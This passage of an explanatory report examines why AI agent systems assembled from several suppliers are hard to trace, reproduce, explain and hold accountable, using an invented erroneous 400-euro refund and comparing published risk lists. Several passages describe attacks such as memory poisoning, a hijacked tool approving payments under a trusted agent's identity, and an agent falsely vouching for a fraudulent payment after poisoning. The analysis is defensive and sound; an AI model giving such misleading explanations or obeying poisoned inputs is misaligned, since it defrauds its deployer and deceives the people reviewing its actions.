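# Risks of AI agent systems built from many parts: transparency, traceability, reproducibility, accountability and compliance

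## How an agent system is built, and five questions to ask about its actions

An AI agent system combines a language model with software that lets it take actions, such as looking up an order, changing a file or sending a payment. The language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces text. The rest of the system supplies the model's input and carries out the actions specified in its output. Companies use these systems for work such as customer support and programming, and often build them from parts that other companies make and run.

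When an agent system does something wrong, people want to know why it happened (transparency), how it came about (traceability), whether it would happen again (reproducibility), who has to answer for it (accountability) and whether it was lawful (compliance). These questions also apply to a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they are much easier to answer there.

### From a single answer to a loop

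*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a single use of a model as a function, y = LM(c), where c is the context (everything the model receives) and y is the output. A shop's chatbot that works this way might read a complaint and reply that the customer seems entitled to a refund. An employee then decides whether to pay. If the reply is wrong, an investigator has one input and one output to examine, and a person will have approved any refund.

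An *agent* is a language model placed in a loop in which it plans, calls tools, reads the results and acts again. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the loop needs a second program around it. This *control software*, which engineers usually call a harness, builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and passes work between agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as the sum of model and harness. The harness has a large effect on results. When Pan and colleagues ran a set of command-line tasks with GPT-5.4 mini under three versions of one harness design, the success rate ranged from 36% to 57.3%.

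*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, uses to handle a request. The control software puts the user's message into a prompt together with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then outputs either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the control software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model's output contains no further request. One message from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls.

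*Tools* are outside programs or services an agent can call, such as a database or a payment service. *Memory* is whatever the control software keeps and feeds back to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides memory into short-term memory (the text now in the prompt), a working scratchpad and a long-term store. Short-term memory is limited because a model can take in only so much text per call. When a conversation in Codex grows too long, the software replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it. Long-term memory lasts beyond the conversation. For example, the control software in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) adds material saved from earlier sessions to the instructions for a new one. The same software can also start *further agents*, give them part of the work and wait for their results. An *agent system* is the combination of agents, models, control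 software, memory and tools.

Many of these connections now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data that Anthropic launched in November 2024. Until then, every new data source needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. The Model Context Protocol project compares the standard to a USB-C port. The release post for the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports nearly half a billion downloads a month of the protocol's main software kits.

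MCP divides the work between a host application, which holds the conversation and the connection to the model, and servers, which offer tools or data. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host; each server receives only the information it needs and cannot see into other servers. The model picks tools from lists that the servers supply, and those lists can change. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but the protocol does not enforce this.

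### A refund of 400 euros

Consider an online shop, E, whose agent answers customers and can pay refunds. E is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use. It has four *suppliers*, companies that each provide one part: the model comes from company A, the control software from B, the payment tool from C and a fraud-checking agent from D. One day the system refunds 400 euros for a coffee machine, although the shop's 30-day return period ended two weeks earlier. The run goes like this:

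1. A customer writes that the machine no longer suits her and asks for her money back. B's software builds a prompt from E's instructions (refund only within 30 days of delivery, run a fraud check above 100 euros), the list of tools, a stored note about this customer and the new message. It sends the prompt to A's model.
2. The model's output contains a short plan and a request to look up the order. B's software queries the shop's database and appends the reply, which gives the price, the delivery date and the date on which someone last edited the record.
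3. The next output is a request for a fraud check. B's software sends the order details to D's agent, which runs a loop of its own on its own data and returns "low risk".
4. The next output is a call to C's payment tool. B's software passes it on, and C pays.
5. The tool's confirmation goes into the prompt, the model produces a polite message to the customer, and the loop ends.

If E uses MCP, the core of the call in step 4 looks roughly like this:

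```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "refund_payment",
            "arguments": {"order": "10482", "amount_eur": 400}}}
```

C receives an order number and an amount. Nothing in the call gives a reason.

The error could have several causes. The model may have used the date of the last edit as the delivery date. The stored note may describe an exception that E made for this customer on another order. The words "low risk" may have been treated as an approval, although D's agent checks for fraud and has no information about return periods. Or B's software may have dropped the 30-day rule when it shortened the prompt. The closing message to the customer could be the same in all four cases.

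None of these explanations would apply to a chatbot that answers once from a single prompt, with no tools, no memory and no second agent. The loop also delays the visible effects of a mistake. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an error at step t that narrows the reasoning at t+2, affects the choice of tool at t+4 and shows up as a failure only at t+7. By then the payment may have gone through and be impossible to recover. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) lists payments among the high-risk, irreversible operations that call for extra checks or a person's confirmation. The only such safeguard in E's system was the fraud check.

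### The five questions, asked of the refund

*Transparency* is whether people can learn how a system works and why it acted as it did. To learn how it works, they need a list of the model and its version, its instructions, its tools and the limits on those tools. Some of this is in B's program code, and Pan and colleagues point out that harness code is often hard to inspect because it mixes prompts, retry rules and stopping rules together. To learn why it acted, they need to know which factors changed the outcome. "The system would have refused if the stored note had been absent" is a good answer, provided that someone has checked it. E could also ask the agent why it paid, but Zhu and colleagues warn that the agent's explanation, however fluent, may not reflect the computation behind the action.

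*Traceability* is whether people can use records to reconstruct the chain from instruction to effect. The central record is the *trace*, a time-ordered account of the system's inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, calls for records that also cover the people and organisations involved, the data, the model versions and the approvals. For the refund, a good answer would contain every prompt exactly as B's software sent it, the database's reply, D's reply and C's transaction number, tied to the call that triggered the payment. The chat transcript contains almost none of this. Even a careful log at B can have gaps. In Codex, for example, the control software receives the model's reasoning as a readable summary plus a block of encrypted text, which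 OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

*Reproducibility* is whether the same starting conditions lead to the same actions again. Models produce text by sampling, so the same prompt can give different outputs. The system's surroundings can also change. D may have updated its agent since the refund, or E's database may now hold a corrected date. IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a public catalogue of AI risks, attributes poor reproducibility to outside services that change or disappear. A useful answer is therefore a rate and the conditions it was measured under, for example that the refund was paid in 40 of 100 runs with the same model version, the same first prompt and the same replies from the database and from D. E learns far more from this than from a single repeat. Reproducibility matters when a team has to repair the system. In *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), a developer at IBM says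 that output a team cannot reproduce is really hard to fix.

*Accountability* is whether an identifiable person or organisation must answer for an action and put it right. Here E bears the loss and will want to know whether it can recover the money from the customer or a supplier. If the system had wrongly refused a refund, the customer would want someone to answer for it. A good answer identifies the organisation responsible, specifies what it owes (an explanation, money or a repair) and ensures that it can deliver. Jenkins and colleagues similarly require that the person in charge of human oversight have the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. An employee at E who sees only the closing message may have the authority to act but lacks the information.

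*Compliance* is whether the system meets the rules that apply to it and whether someone can show that it does. This is a separate question from whether the refund was a mistake. Paying 400 euros to a customer who had no right to it breaks the shop's own policy but quite possibly no law. A correct refund could still involve a breach, for instance if E sent personal data to D without a legal basis. A good answer therefore goes rule by rule, through consumer law, payment rules, data protection and E's contracts, and gives the evidence for each. Jenkins and colleagues note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires the organisation that controls personal data to be able to demonstrate that it follows the regulation's principles.

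### How the answers depend on one another

The trace helps answer most of the other questions. A *replay* repeats a recorded agent run, using recorded outputs for some or all of its parts. To replay the refund, E needs the original replies from the database and D, and a stand-in for C's tool so that the replay doesn't pay out another 400 euros. If nobody kept those replies, E can still send the same customer message through the live system, but that is a new run under new conditions.

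A replay in turn lets E test causes, because E can change one thing and leave the others alone. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, give a formula for what such a test would measure. The causal contribution of a party p to a harm ω in a run τ is

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ],

where τ₋ₚ is the same run with p's part in it removed or neutralised. Suppose, with invented figures, that replays of the refund end in a payment 90 times in 100, and only 20 times in 100 once E replaces D's "low risk" with a blank reply. D's contribution is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Deleting the stored note, which E's own staff wrote, might bring the rate down to 20 in 100 as well, and E's contribution would also be 0.7. The two add up to more than 1 because the payment needed both. They are measures of influence, and turning them into shares of blame takes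 a further rule.

Hu and colleagues supply such a rule. They scale the parties' shares so that these, together with a remainder for institutions such as certifiers, add up to 1. They count a party's contribution only if that party could reasonably have foreseen the harm. This condition matters for D, which may have had no reason to expect that a fraud score would be treated as permission to pay. Hu and colleagues do not assume that κ can be observed directly, so investigators have to approximate it from traces, records of permissions and replays with one element altered. Without a trace or a replay, E has four plausible explanations for the refund and little means of choosing between them.

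Accountability does not depend entirely on the trace, because law or contract can settle in advance who must answer for a failure. E's contract with B could make B bear any refund that breaks a written rule, whichever part failed, and some laws impose liability without proof of fault. Under such a contract, E would need to prove that the payment broke the rule, which it can do with the order record and a bank statement, but not why the model's output contained the call. Jenkins and colleagues write that accountability "ultimately depends on traceability", and this seems right for questions of fault. E can hardly claim against D for a bad fraud check without a record of what D's agent received and returned. Without a trace, E also can't fix the problem, and B can't recover the money from whoever caused it.

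A complete trace can still leave the decision unexplained. E's log might show the delivery date, the stored note, the words "low risk" and then the call to C, all in the right order, without showing which of them mattered. Explaining each part separately may not solve this. Zhu and colleagues imagine an investigator who has an image map of what a system's perception component responded to, a set of weights over the words in its reasoning and a log of its tool use, but no common scale for comparing them. Replaying the run has the same limit. If all 100 replays end in a payment, the behaviour is perfectly reproducible, but E still has to vary the inputs to find out what causes it.

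Compliance draws on all of this, since a regulator or a court will want records and reasons. Jenkins and colleagues insist, however, that logs and explanations serve as compliance mechanisms only if they are faithful to what the system did, suit the people who read them and connect to actual duties and powers to intervene. Keeping records can also conflict with compliance. A full trace of the refund contains the customer's name, her purchases, the note about her and D's assessment of her honesty, and data protection law limits how much of that E may keep and for how long. Model suppliers face the same conflict. OpenAI lets some customers opt for zero data retention, and Bolin explains that Codex resends the entire conversation with each request partly to support them. The supplier holds no copy of those customers' conversations, so if neither the deployer nor the maker of the control software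 has kept one, there may be no record to trace.

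## What published risk lists say, and where they disagree

A deployer such as E, the online shop in the refund example, can start from a published list of what may go wrong with an agent system. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) puts the number of AI risk taxonomies at 74 or more. Five prominent lists that deal with agents come from a technology company, an audit firm, a community of security specialists, a regulator in Singapore and a group of national cyber security agencies. These lists put the five questions about the refund under very different headings, and one list has no entry for any of them.

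### Who wrote the lists, and from what

IBM's AI Risk Atlas is the oldest of the five. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes a catalogue drawn from earlier research, real examples and expert opinion. The catalogue began as a list of risks for generative AI in general, and it sorts them by whether they originate in a model's input, its operation, its output or outside the technology. By May 2025 IBM had added entries on agents. One of these, *Lack of AI agent transparency risk for AI*, is listed under Governance. It attributes the lack of transparency to thin documentation and to poor insight into how an agent works and interacts with other agents and tools. It adds that companies may disclose little to protect trade secrets. Researchers have since used the atlas in interviews with developers.

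Eticas, which sells AI audits, developed its taxonomy from work on more than fifty systems in twelve sectors. The July 2026 version lists 70 kinds of risk in 10 categories. To set the scope of each entry, Galdon Clavell and colleagues merge risks that an auditor would always test together and split any risk that needs two methods. Agentic AI has its own category, but the five problems are mostly in other categories. Accountability, audit trails and compliance come under Governance, and explanations come under Transparency and Explainability. The closest entry to reproducibility is "consistency", under Reliability.

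OWASP, an open community of software security specialists, reports that more than 100 people and organisations contributed to its list over more than a year (OWASP, 2025). A review board with members from NIST (the US standards agency), the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute then evaluated it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) has ten entries: goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. Galdon Clavell and colleagues credit the list with an entry on "insufficient observability", but it has no such entry. Traceability does appear among the countermeasures. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by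 the list's co-lead, advises organisations to log everything with provenance, a record of where each item came from.

IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and communications technology, published the first version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. That version collected current good practice from government agencies and leading companies. Version 1.5 followed in May and was updated on 5 June. LatticeFlow's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is the company's own breakdown of version 1.5. It lists 18 risks and 94 controls, 48 of them distinct. One risk is that agents from outside suppliers can be opaque. The customer may not know what the agent bases its output on or how it stores data, and E is in this position with D's fraud-checking agent.

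*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) sorts risks into five groups, which concern privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with two US security agencies, CISA and the NSA, and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA announced it on 30 April (NSA, 2026) and CISA a day later (CISA, 2026).

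The accountability group covers all five problems. In its example, which closely resembles the refund case, several agents together approve a payment that turns out to be wrong, and scattered logs and opaque reasoning make it hard to explain the outcome, assign responsibility or demonstrate compliance. The agencies add that identical prompts may lead to different actions, which makes behavior harder to reproduce, and that logs can grow so long and repetitive that the useful part is hard to extract.

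| List | Written by | Basis | Where the five problems appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Atlas | Bagehorn and colleagues and others at IBM | Research, real examples, experts | Transparency under Governance; reproducibility in an entry of its own; close matches for Eticas's governance risks |
| Eticas taxonomy | Galdon Clavell and colleagues | The firm's own audits | Governance, Transparency and Explainability, and Reliability; not under Agentic AI |
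| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP contributors | Incidents, consultation, expert review | No entry for any of the five; logging is a countermeasure |
| Singapore framework | IMDA | Practice in agencies and companies | Opacity of outside agents is a risk; logging, explanation and allocation of responsibility are controls |
| Careful adoption guidance | Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies | Joint drafting, with invented scenarios | All five under Accountability risks |

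### Risks that agents create and risks that they make worse

IBM divides agent risks into those specific to agents and those that agents amplify. It labels its transparency entry "Amplified by agentic AI", which seems right because users of an ordinary chatbot also get little documentation, and an agent adds tools and other agents that need documenting. A call to a tool that doesn't exist would be specific to agents, since a chatbot without tools can't make one.

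Reproducibility seems to be a clear case of amplification, because sampling makes even a single answer vary and a loop multiplies the variation. Suppose each model output has a 98% chance (an invented figure) of leading to the same next step as in the previous run, regardless of what happened earlier. A run of four outputs, like the refund, would then repeat in full 92% of the time, and a run of 100 outputs only 13% of the time.

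Besides randomness, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention changing inputs from the system's surroundings, which can change the course of a second run even if the model is deterministic. A chatbot answering from one fixed prompt does not have this problem. Reproducibility therefore involves both kinds of risk that IBM distinguishes, and making the model deterministic would remove only the part that agents amplify.

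Unclear accountability is likewise partly an existing risk amplified and partly a newer one. When a shop's chatbot gives bad advice, the shop and the model's supplier can already argue over whose fault it was, and each further supplier amplifies the problem by adding a party to the argument. The newer part is that an agent's answer can lead to a payment without any employee reading it and deciding to pay. Ordinary software has made payments without human approval for decades, but a programmer wrote the rule that triggered them. In E's system, no person approved the refund and no written rule produced it.

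IMDA separates the new from the familiar differently than IBM does. In its first version, it calls the risks themselves "familiar" and treats their sources as new: planning, tools and the protocols that connect agents. This division is probably more useful to E when something has gone wrong, because it points to a part that someone can inspect. IBM's labels help E decide whether it can extend the checks it already runs on a chatbot or has to design new ones.

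### How agent risks map onto existing frameworks

Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared eight of their risk categories with 18 outside frameworks, including laws, technical standards and other risk lists. For each pair, they recorded the closest match between any one risk in the category and the framework. Agentic AI has a close match in 5 frameworks, only a weaker match in 2 and no match in 11. The two weaker matches are with the EU's AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is among the 11 with no match. Bias and Fairness has close matches in 12 frameworks.

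Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute the low number of close matches for agents to timing. Legislators and standards bodies work on cycles of several years, while agents came into use within about eighteen months, and the frameworks that cover agents directly all date from 2025 or later. This is plausible, but the comparison also shows a close match with AIR 2024, a list of 314 risk types that researchers extracted in 2024 from regulations and company policies. Low totals also aren't unique to agents, since Environmental Impact has only four close matches. The kinds of framework that match are more informative than the total. They class seven of the 18 frameworks as compliance frameworks, meaning binding law or standards against which an auditor can assess conformity. Only one of the seven, a certification scheme for agents called AIUC-1, closely matches the agent category.

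Other parts of the comparison matter more for the five questions. The Governance category has close matches in 8 of the 18 frameworks, and Transparency and Explainability has them in 12. So the older frameworks cover responsibility, records and explanations, but they weren't written with agents in mind. Neither OWASP's list nor the Agentic Profile of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has a match in either category. The documents where E can find detailed advice about agents therefore have little on accountability, while the detailed duties are in documents written for other kinds of system.

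There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Eticas's own auditors did the matching by hand and call it tentative, and the company sells audits, which gaps create demand for. The paper's description of the Cloud Security Alliance profile includes accountability along chains of delegation, which seems inconsistent with the missing governance match. A law on record-keeping can also bind the deployer of an agent without mentioning agents, so a missing match doesn't mean that no duty applies.

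### Attackers and duties

OWASP's list comes from computer security, where people usually ask what an adversary could do. Of the ten one-sentence definitions on Sotiropoulos's slides, three open with attackers or adversaries, and most of the others describe poisoning, tampering or impersonation. None of this happened in the refund. The stored note may have misled the system, but E's own staff wrote it in good faith, so "memory poisoning" is the wrong name for it. The closest entry is cascading failures, which Sotiropoulos defines as the spread of "a single fault or malicious event" through linked agents. Taking D's "low risk" as an approval might count as this kind of failure.

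Governance lists start from what an organisation should have in place. Eticas defines governance risk as inadequate structures, accountability mechanisms, documentation or compliance processes. The refund clearly fits this definition, because nobody at E had required a person to confirm payments outside the return period. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call governance the primary failure in real incidents. This is an informed opinion based on their experience as auditors, who are often called in when governance is in doubt. They give no count of incidents.

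The two approaches lead to different views of explanations. In LatticeFlow's breakdown of the Singapore framework, an agent's recommendation in a sensitive workflow should come with the data considered, the key factors and any uncertainties, so that a reviewer can evaluate it. Sotiropoulos lists "fake explainability" as something attackers exploit. In his example, an agent reports that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, but a poisoned memory entry has influenced the check, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment. Both points are sound, so E should not count an explanation as a safeguard until someone has tested whether it is true.

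E also needs both governance and security approaches for its records. The security agencies describe an attacker who takes over a minor tool in a purchasing agent's workflow and uses the agent's excessive permissions to approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the payments run under a trusted agent's identity. A governance review could therefore confirm that E keeps complete logs without detecting that they point to the wrong actor. Even if a security review locked down every password, it could leave open who compensates a customer after an honest mistake. The agencies' guidance covers more of these issues than the other security list does. It recommends keeping agents in environments where they cannot write to the logs and tells organisations to settle who owns the risk.

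### Accountability as a risk and as a remedy

IMDA treats accountability as a response to risk. Its first version lists five harmful outcomes: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. It asks organisations to make humans "meaningfully accountable" by dividing responsibilities clearly, internally and with outside suppliers, and by requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. IMDA recognises that involving several parties can diffuse accountability, but treats this as a reason to allocate it well rather than as a separate harm.

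The security agencies use "accountability" in both ways. It is one of their five groups of risk and also a heading in their advice to developers. Under that heading they recommend logging by default, a unified log of exchanges between agents, tools for interpreting decisions, and references showing where key parts of a response came from. These measures would help E trace and explain the refund, but none of them determines who bears the 400 euros. The advice to define legal accountability appears separately, under governance.

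The choice of label matters because a company can choose to accept a risk. LatticeFlow's breakdown includes a step in which the organisation formally accepts whatever risk remains. If E enters "unclear responsibility" in its risk register, a manager may accept a possible loss of 400 euros. If E instead makes assigning responsibility a condition of launch, it has to agree with B, C and D on who pays before the system makes its first refund.

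Treating accountability only as a remedy also has a drawback, because nobody may check whether the remedy works. LatticeFlow places the control on allocating responsibilities under only one of the 18 risks, "agent sprawl", the spread of agents without central management. A shop with a single agent system could work through the other 17 risks without seeing that control, even though accountability is one of the four main parts of IMDA's first version. E would do better to assign responsibility first and then test the assignment, for example by asking the responsible employee to obtain D's record of a particular fraud check.

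### What the lists are evidence of

A risk list records what informed people think may go wrong, and sometimes shows that it has gone wrong at least once. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that theirs "are not theoretical risks", and their launch post cites an incident or exploit for six of the ten entries. One case proves that a failure is possible, but estimating how often it happens also requires counting the runs in which nothing went wrong. IBM states that the press examples in its atlas are for illustration only.

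Agreement between the lists is also weaker evidence than it appears, because their makers draw on one another. Sotiropoulos's slides name the NCSC, the name of the British cyber security centre, among the organisations consulted on OWASP's list. The British centre also co-wrote the agencies' guidance, which refers readers to OWASP for threat modelling. IBM's open-source toolkit includes the Eticas taxonomy.

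Eticas comes closest to saying how bad a risk is. Its worked example concerns whether a model reveals email addresses that appear in its prompt. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published results for GPT-4-0314, a 2023 model, which disclosed the addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of disclosure, 51% after one example and 84% after three. They convert each rate into a severity score, and the worst score gives the model the lowest of five grades. The conversion involves judgement. The top severity band starts at a disclosure rate of 60% for addresses that a user supplied, but at 30% for personal data memorised in training, because the user does not know that the data is there.

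That tests how a model handles private data, without tools or other agents. Eticas has run the full procedure on selected risks in two categories, privacy and bias. It has defined a method for governance but not yet demonstrated it from start to finish. The five categories that Eticas's method covers do not include Transparency and Explainability or Agentic AI. The security agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This may well be good advice, but to decide whether a 400-euro refund is low-risk, E would need to know how often its system pays refunds wrongly and how much of that money it gets back.

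## Why several suppliers can make each problem worse

E, the shop in the refund example, depends on four other companies, which is normal. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the outside systems that a customer-service agent able to pay refunds commonly uses: a customer database, a ticketing system, a payment gateway, an email or chat service and a knowledge base. A different company may run each one.

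Few deployers can see the whole network behind their system. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 makers of large models, searched more than 13,000 public documents for links between organisations that build, fund or use AI, and found about 9,700 organisations. The documents leave out private deals, and coverage is best around the large model makers, so E might learn who hosts A's model but probably not where D gets its data.

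The case that several suppliers make things worse rests on five mechanisms, which correspond roughly to the five questions about the refund.

### Records that stop at the company boundary

To trace the refund, E has to join records from B, C and D. Suppose B logs the run under a run number, D logs its fraud check under a case number and C logs the payment under a transaction number. The order number, 10482, may appear in all three logs, but it identifies the order, not the run. If the system checked the same order twice, once at the sale and once at the refund, D's log may not show which check came before the payment.

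Each organisation can log what its own agents do, but without shared infrastructure nobody can join those logs across organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a "broken attribution chain". The paper presents an analytical framework and infers the risk from how such systems are built.

The same difficulty arises in ordinary computer networks. *From Alert Floods to Precedence Forests* (2026) describes LOGOS, a program that reconstructs the order of events in an IT failure by linking alerts that mention the same equipment. The reconstruction breaks at the boundary between neighbouring systems that use different identifiers. LOGOS doesn't deal with agents, but E would face the same obstacle.

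Permissions also make actions harder to trace. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that four different parties may make the request, choose the action, hold the credentials and receive the call. In the refund, the customer makes the request, A's model chooses the action, B's software holds the credentials and C receives the call. C's log shows a valid request from E's account, whatever led to it. After reviewing 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues conclude that few documented deployments reliably ensure that important actions can be traced to a person, stay within what that person delegated and can be challenged afterwards.

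### Parts that change without notice

Suppose E sends the same customer message through the system a week later and the agent refuses the refund. Any of the suppliers may have changed its part. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) write that suppliers regularly update their models and reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will. Customers may not see the change, or may lack the capacity to test again. Cobbe and colleagues argue from examples and earlier research and give no rate of unannounced changes.

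Even careful logging at B may miss some changes. *Position is Power* (2025) examines system prompts, the standing instructions that accompany a user's text. Each company in a chain can add its own, and the others often don't know about them. E could therefore have a complete record of what B's software sent to A and still lack the model's full input.

Cobbe and colleagues note that the companies involved can also differ from one run to the next, because one service's output may determine which service is used next. E requires a fraud check only for refunds above 100 euros, so a 60-euro refund would never have reached D. If E tests its system only on small refunds, it learns nothing about D's effect on large ones.

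### Trade secrets, and knowledge that nobody has

E can ask D why its agent returned "low risk". D has a commercial reason to refuse, and also a legitimate one, because publishing its scoring method would help fraudsters. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that companies in AI supply chains keep their knowledge of risks to themselves, "most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality", so the customer never receives it. The motive is an inference.

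Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a company cannot see its own supply chain. A company generally knows which companies it deals with directly, and perhaps which ones they deal with. E knows D but may not know that D's agent also runs on A's model, which means a single fault at A could affect both the refund decision and the fraud check on it.

Full disclosure would help only partly, because some risks arise from how parts interact and appear only in use, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* also notes. D could publish everything it knows about its agent without mentioning return periods. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) similarly argues that model makers cannot fully anticipate risks that depend on the particular tools and setting. Deployers know the setting better but generally have less technical expertise.

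### Contracts, and tools without one

Suppose that, in their terms, A tells customers to check all outputs, B limits its liability to one month's fee, C makes E answerable for any request that carries E's credentials, and D describes its score as advice. Each clause is defensible, but together they leave E with the whole loss. Cobbe and colleagues explain that a customer might accept such terms because a large supplier depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on the supplier for its business. The supplier can therefore offer a standard contract on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

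The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a similar pattern in the 1990s, when software sellers claimed ownership of their products while denying as much responsibility as they could for what the products did. Today's suppliers also run the software, so they keep control of it after the sale. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that moving responsibility onto users can undermine risk management if the users have no practical control. How far courts will enforce the disclaimers is a separate question.

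If an agent finds a tool while it is running, there may be no contract with the tool's maker. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. Suppose B's software let the agent search such a repository, and the agent picked an unknown company's parcel-tracking tool to confirm the delivery date. E would have sent customer data to a company it has no agreement with, which could breach data protection law, and E would have no contractual right to that company's logs. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, makers of third-party tools fall outside the main roles in the EU's AI Act, which relies largely on contracts to reach them.

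The count measures how many tools exist, not how often business agents pick one that the deployer hasn't approved. E's actual refund involved no unapproved tool, and E can keep the agent from using one by restricting it to a fixed list.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The firmest numbers so far describe scale, with thousands of organisations and well over a hundred thousand tools. Support for the five mechanisms comes mainly from argument, and the works above give no rates for lost records or unannounced changes. The figures below are therefore invented and illustrate only how small problems can multiply.

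Suppose that a fifth supplier, F, hosts E's order database. Each of the five keeps a usable record of its part in an action, which E can link to the others, with probability 0.9. If the suppliers succeed or fail independently, the probability that E can reconstruct the whole chain is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

Suppose also that each supplier changes its part at random times, on average once every 30 days. The probability that one supplier changes nothing for a week is e^(−7/30) ≈ 0.79. The probability that five independent suppliers all change nothing that week is e^(−35/30) ≈ 0.31. If record-keeping is also independent of these changes, the probability that E has both a complete record and an unchanged system a week after the refund is 0.59 × 0.31 ≈ 0.18. With a single supplier it would be 0.9 × 0.79 ≈ 0.71.

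Real suppliers are unlikely to be independent. If all five store their logs with the same cloud company and lose them in the same outages, the probability of a complete record is 0.9, the same as for one supplier. If their failures never coincide, it falls to 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Assuming independence gives 0.59, which is near the pessimistic end of this range. The chance of a week without updates could vary even more. If all five suppliers always update together, it stays at 0.79. If each updates exactly every 30 days and their dates fall six days apart, every week has an update.

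Linking records also requires the suppliers to cooperate. If the five suppliers never agreed on a common identifier, E may be unable to join the logs even if each company keeps its own carefully, and the figure of 0.9 is too high.

Another weakness is that the calculation depends on the number of parts, not the number of companies. If E built all five parts itself and changed each one just as often, the chance of a week without changes would still be 0.31. But E would know about the changes, and could postpone them or reinstall an old version for a replay. The argument about suppliers depends on E losing this knowledge and control when other companies supply the parts.

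### The problem of many hands

Assigning responsibility for joint work was difficult long before AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the usual solutions, which rely on hierarchy or collective responsibility, and proposed judging each person individually.

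Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, holds people responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse for an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Applied to companies, the same test can make D responsible even if it did not foresee this particular refund. If D knew that customers tended to treat "low risk" as an approval, it should have warned them.

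Thompson also addresses the common excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Suppose either the stored note or D's reply was enough on its own to produce the payment in 90 of 100 replays. Removing only one still leaves 90 payments, so κ, Hu and colleagues' measure of causal contribution, is zero for each. Their rule would give neither input any weight, although together they brought about the payment. Thompson instead counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act. E can apply this test by deleting the note from every replay and then comparing runs with and without D's reply.

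The philosophers Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call it "too quick" to conclude that joint action leaves a shortfall in individual responsibility, and they blame the method used to reach such conclusions. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, are more pessimistic about agents because no single actor controls every link in the causal chain, but they also insist that people's choices about permissions, training and deployment underlie whatever a system appears to decide. Somebody at E allowed the agent to pay 400 euros without approval, and that person may be easier to identify than the cause of the model's output.

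Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) summarises her analysis: no one in a company makes all the development decisions, different groups write different modules, and the finished system often depends on other companies' software. The most visible cause of a mishap may therefore be far from the relevant decision. In the refund, the visible cause is C's payment tool, which did what the call specified.

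Cobbe and colleagues argue that supply chains have changed the problem. A software vendor used to build other people's components into a product and sell it, whereas B's software connects services that A, C and D still run and control. Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as a relationship in which one party explains its conduct to another that can impose consequences, such as a regulator. The accountability horizon weakens this relationship for both parties. A customer of E may not know that D exists, and D may not know that it will one day owe that customer an explanation, so it doesn't know which records to keep.

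### When every part passes its audit

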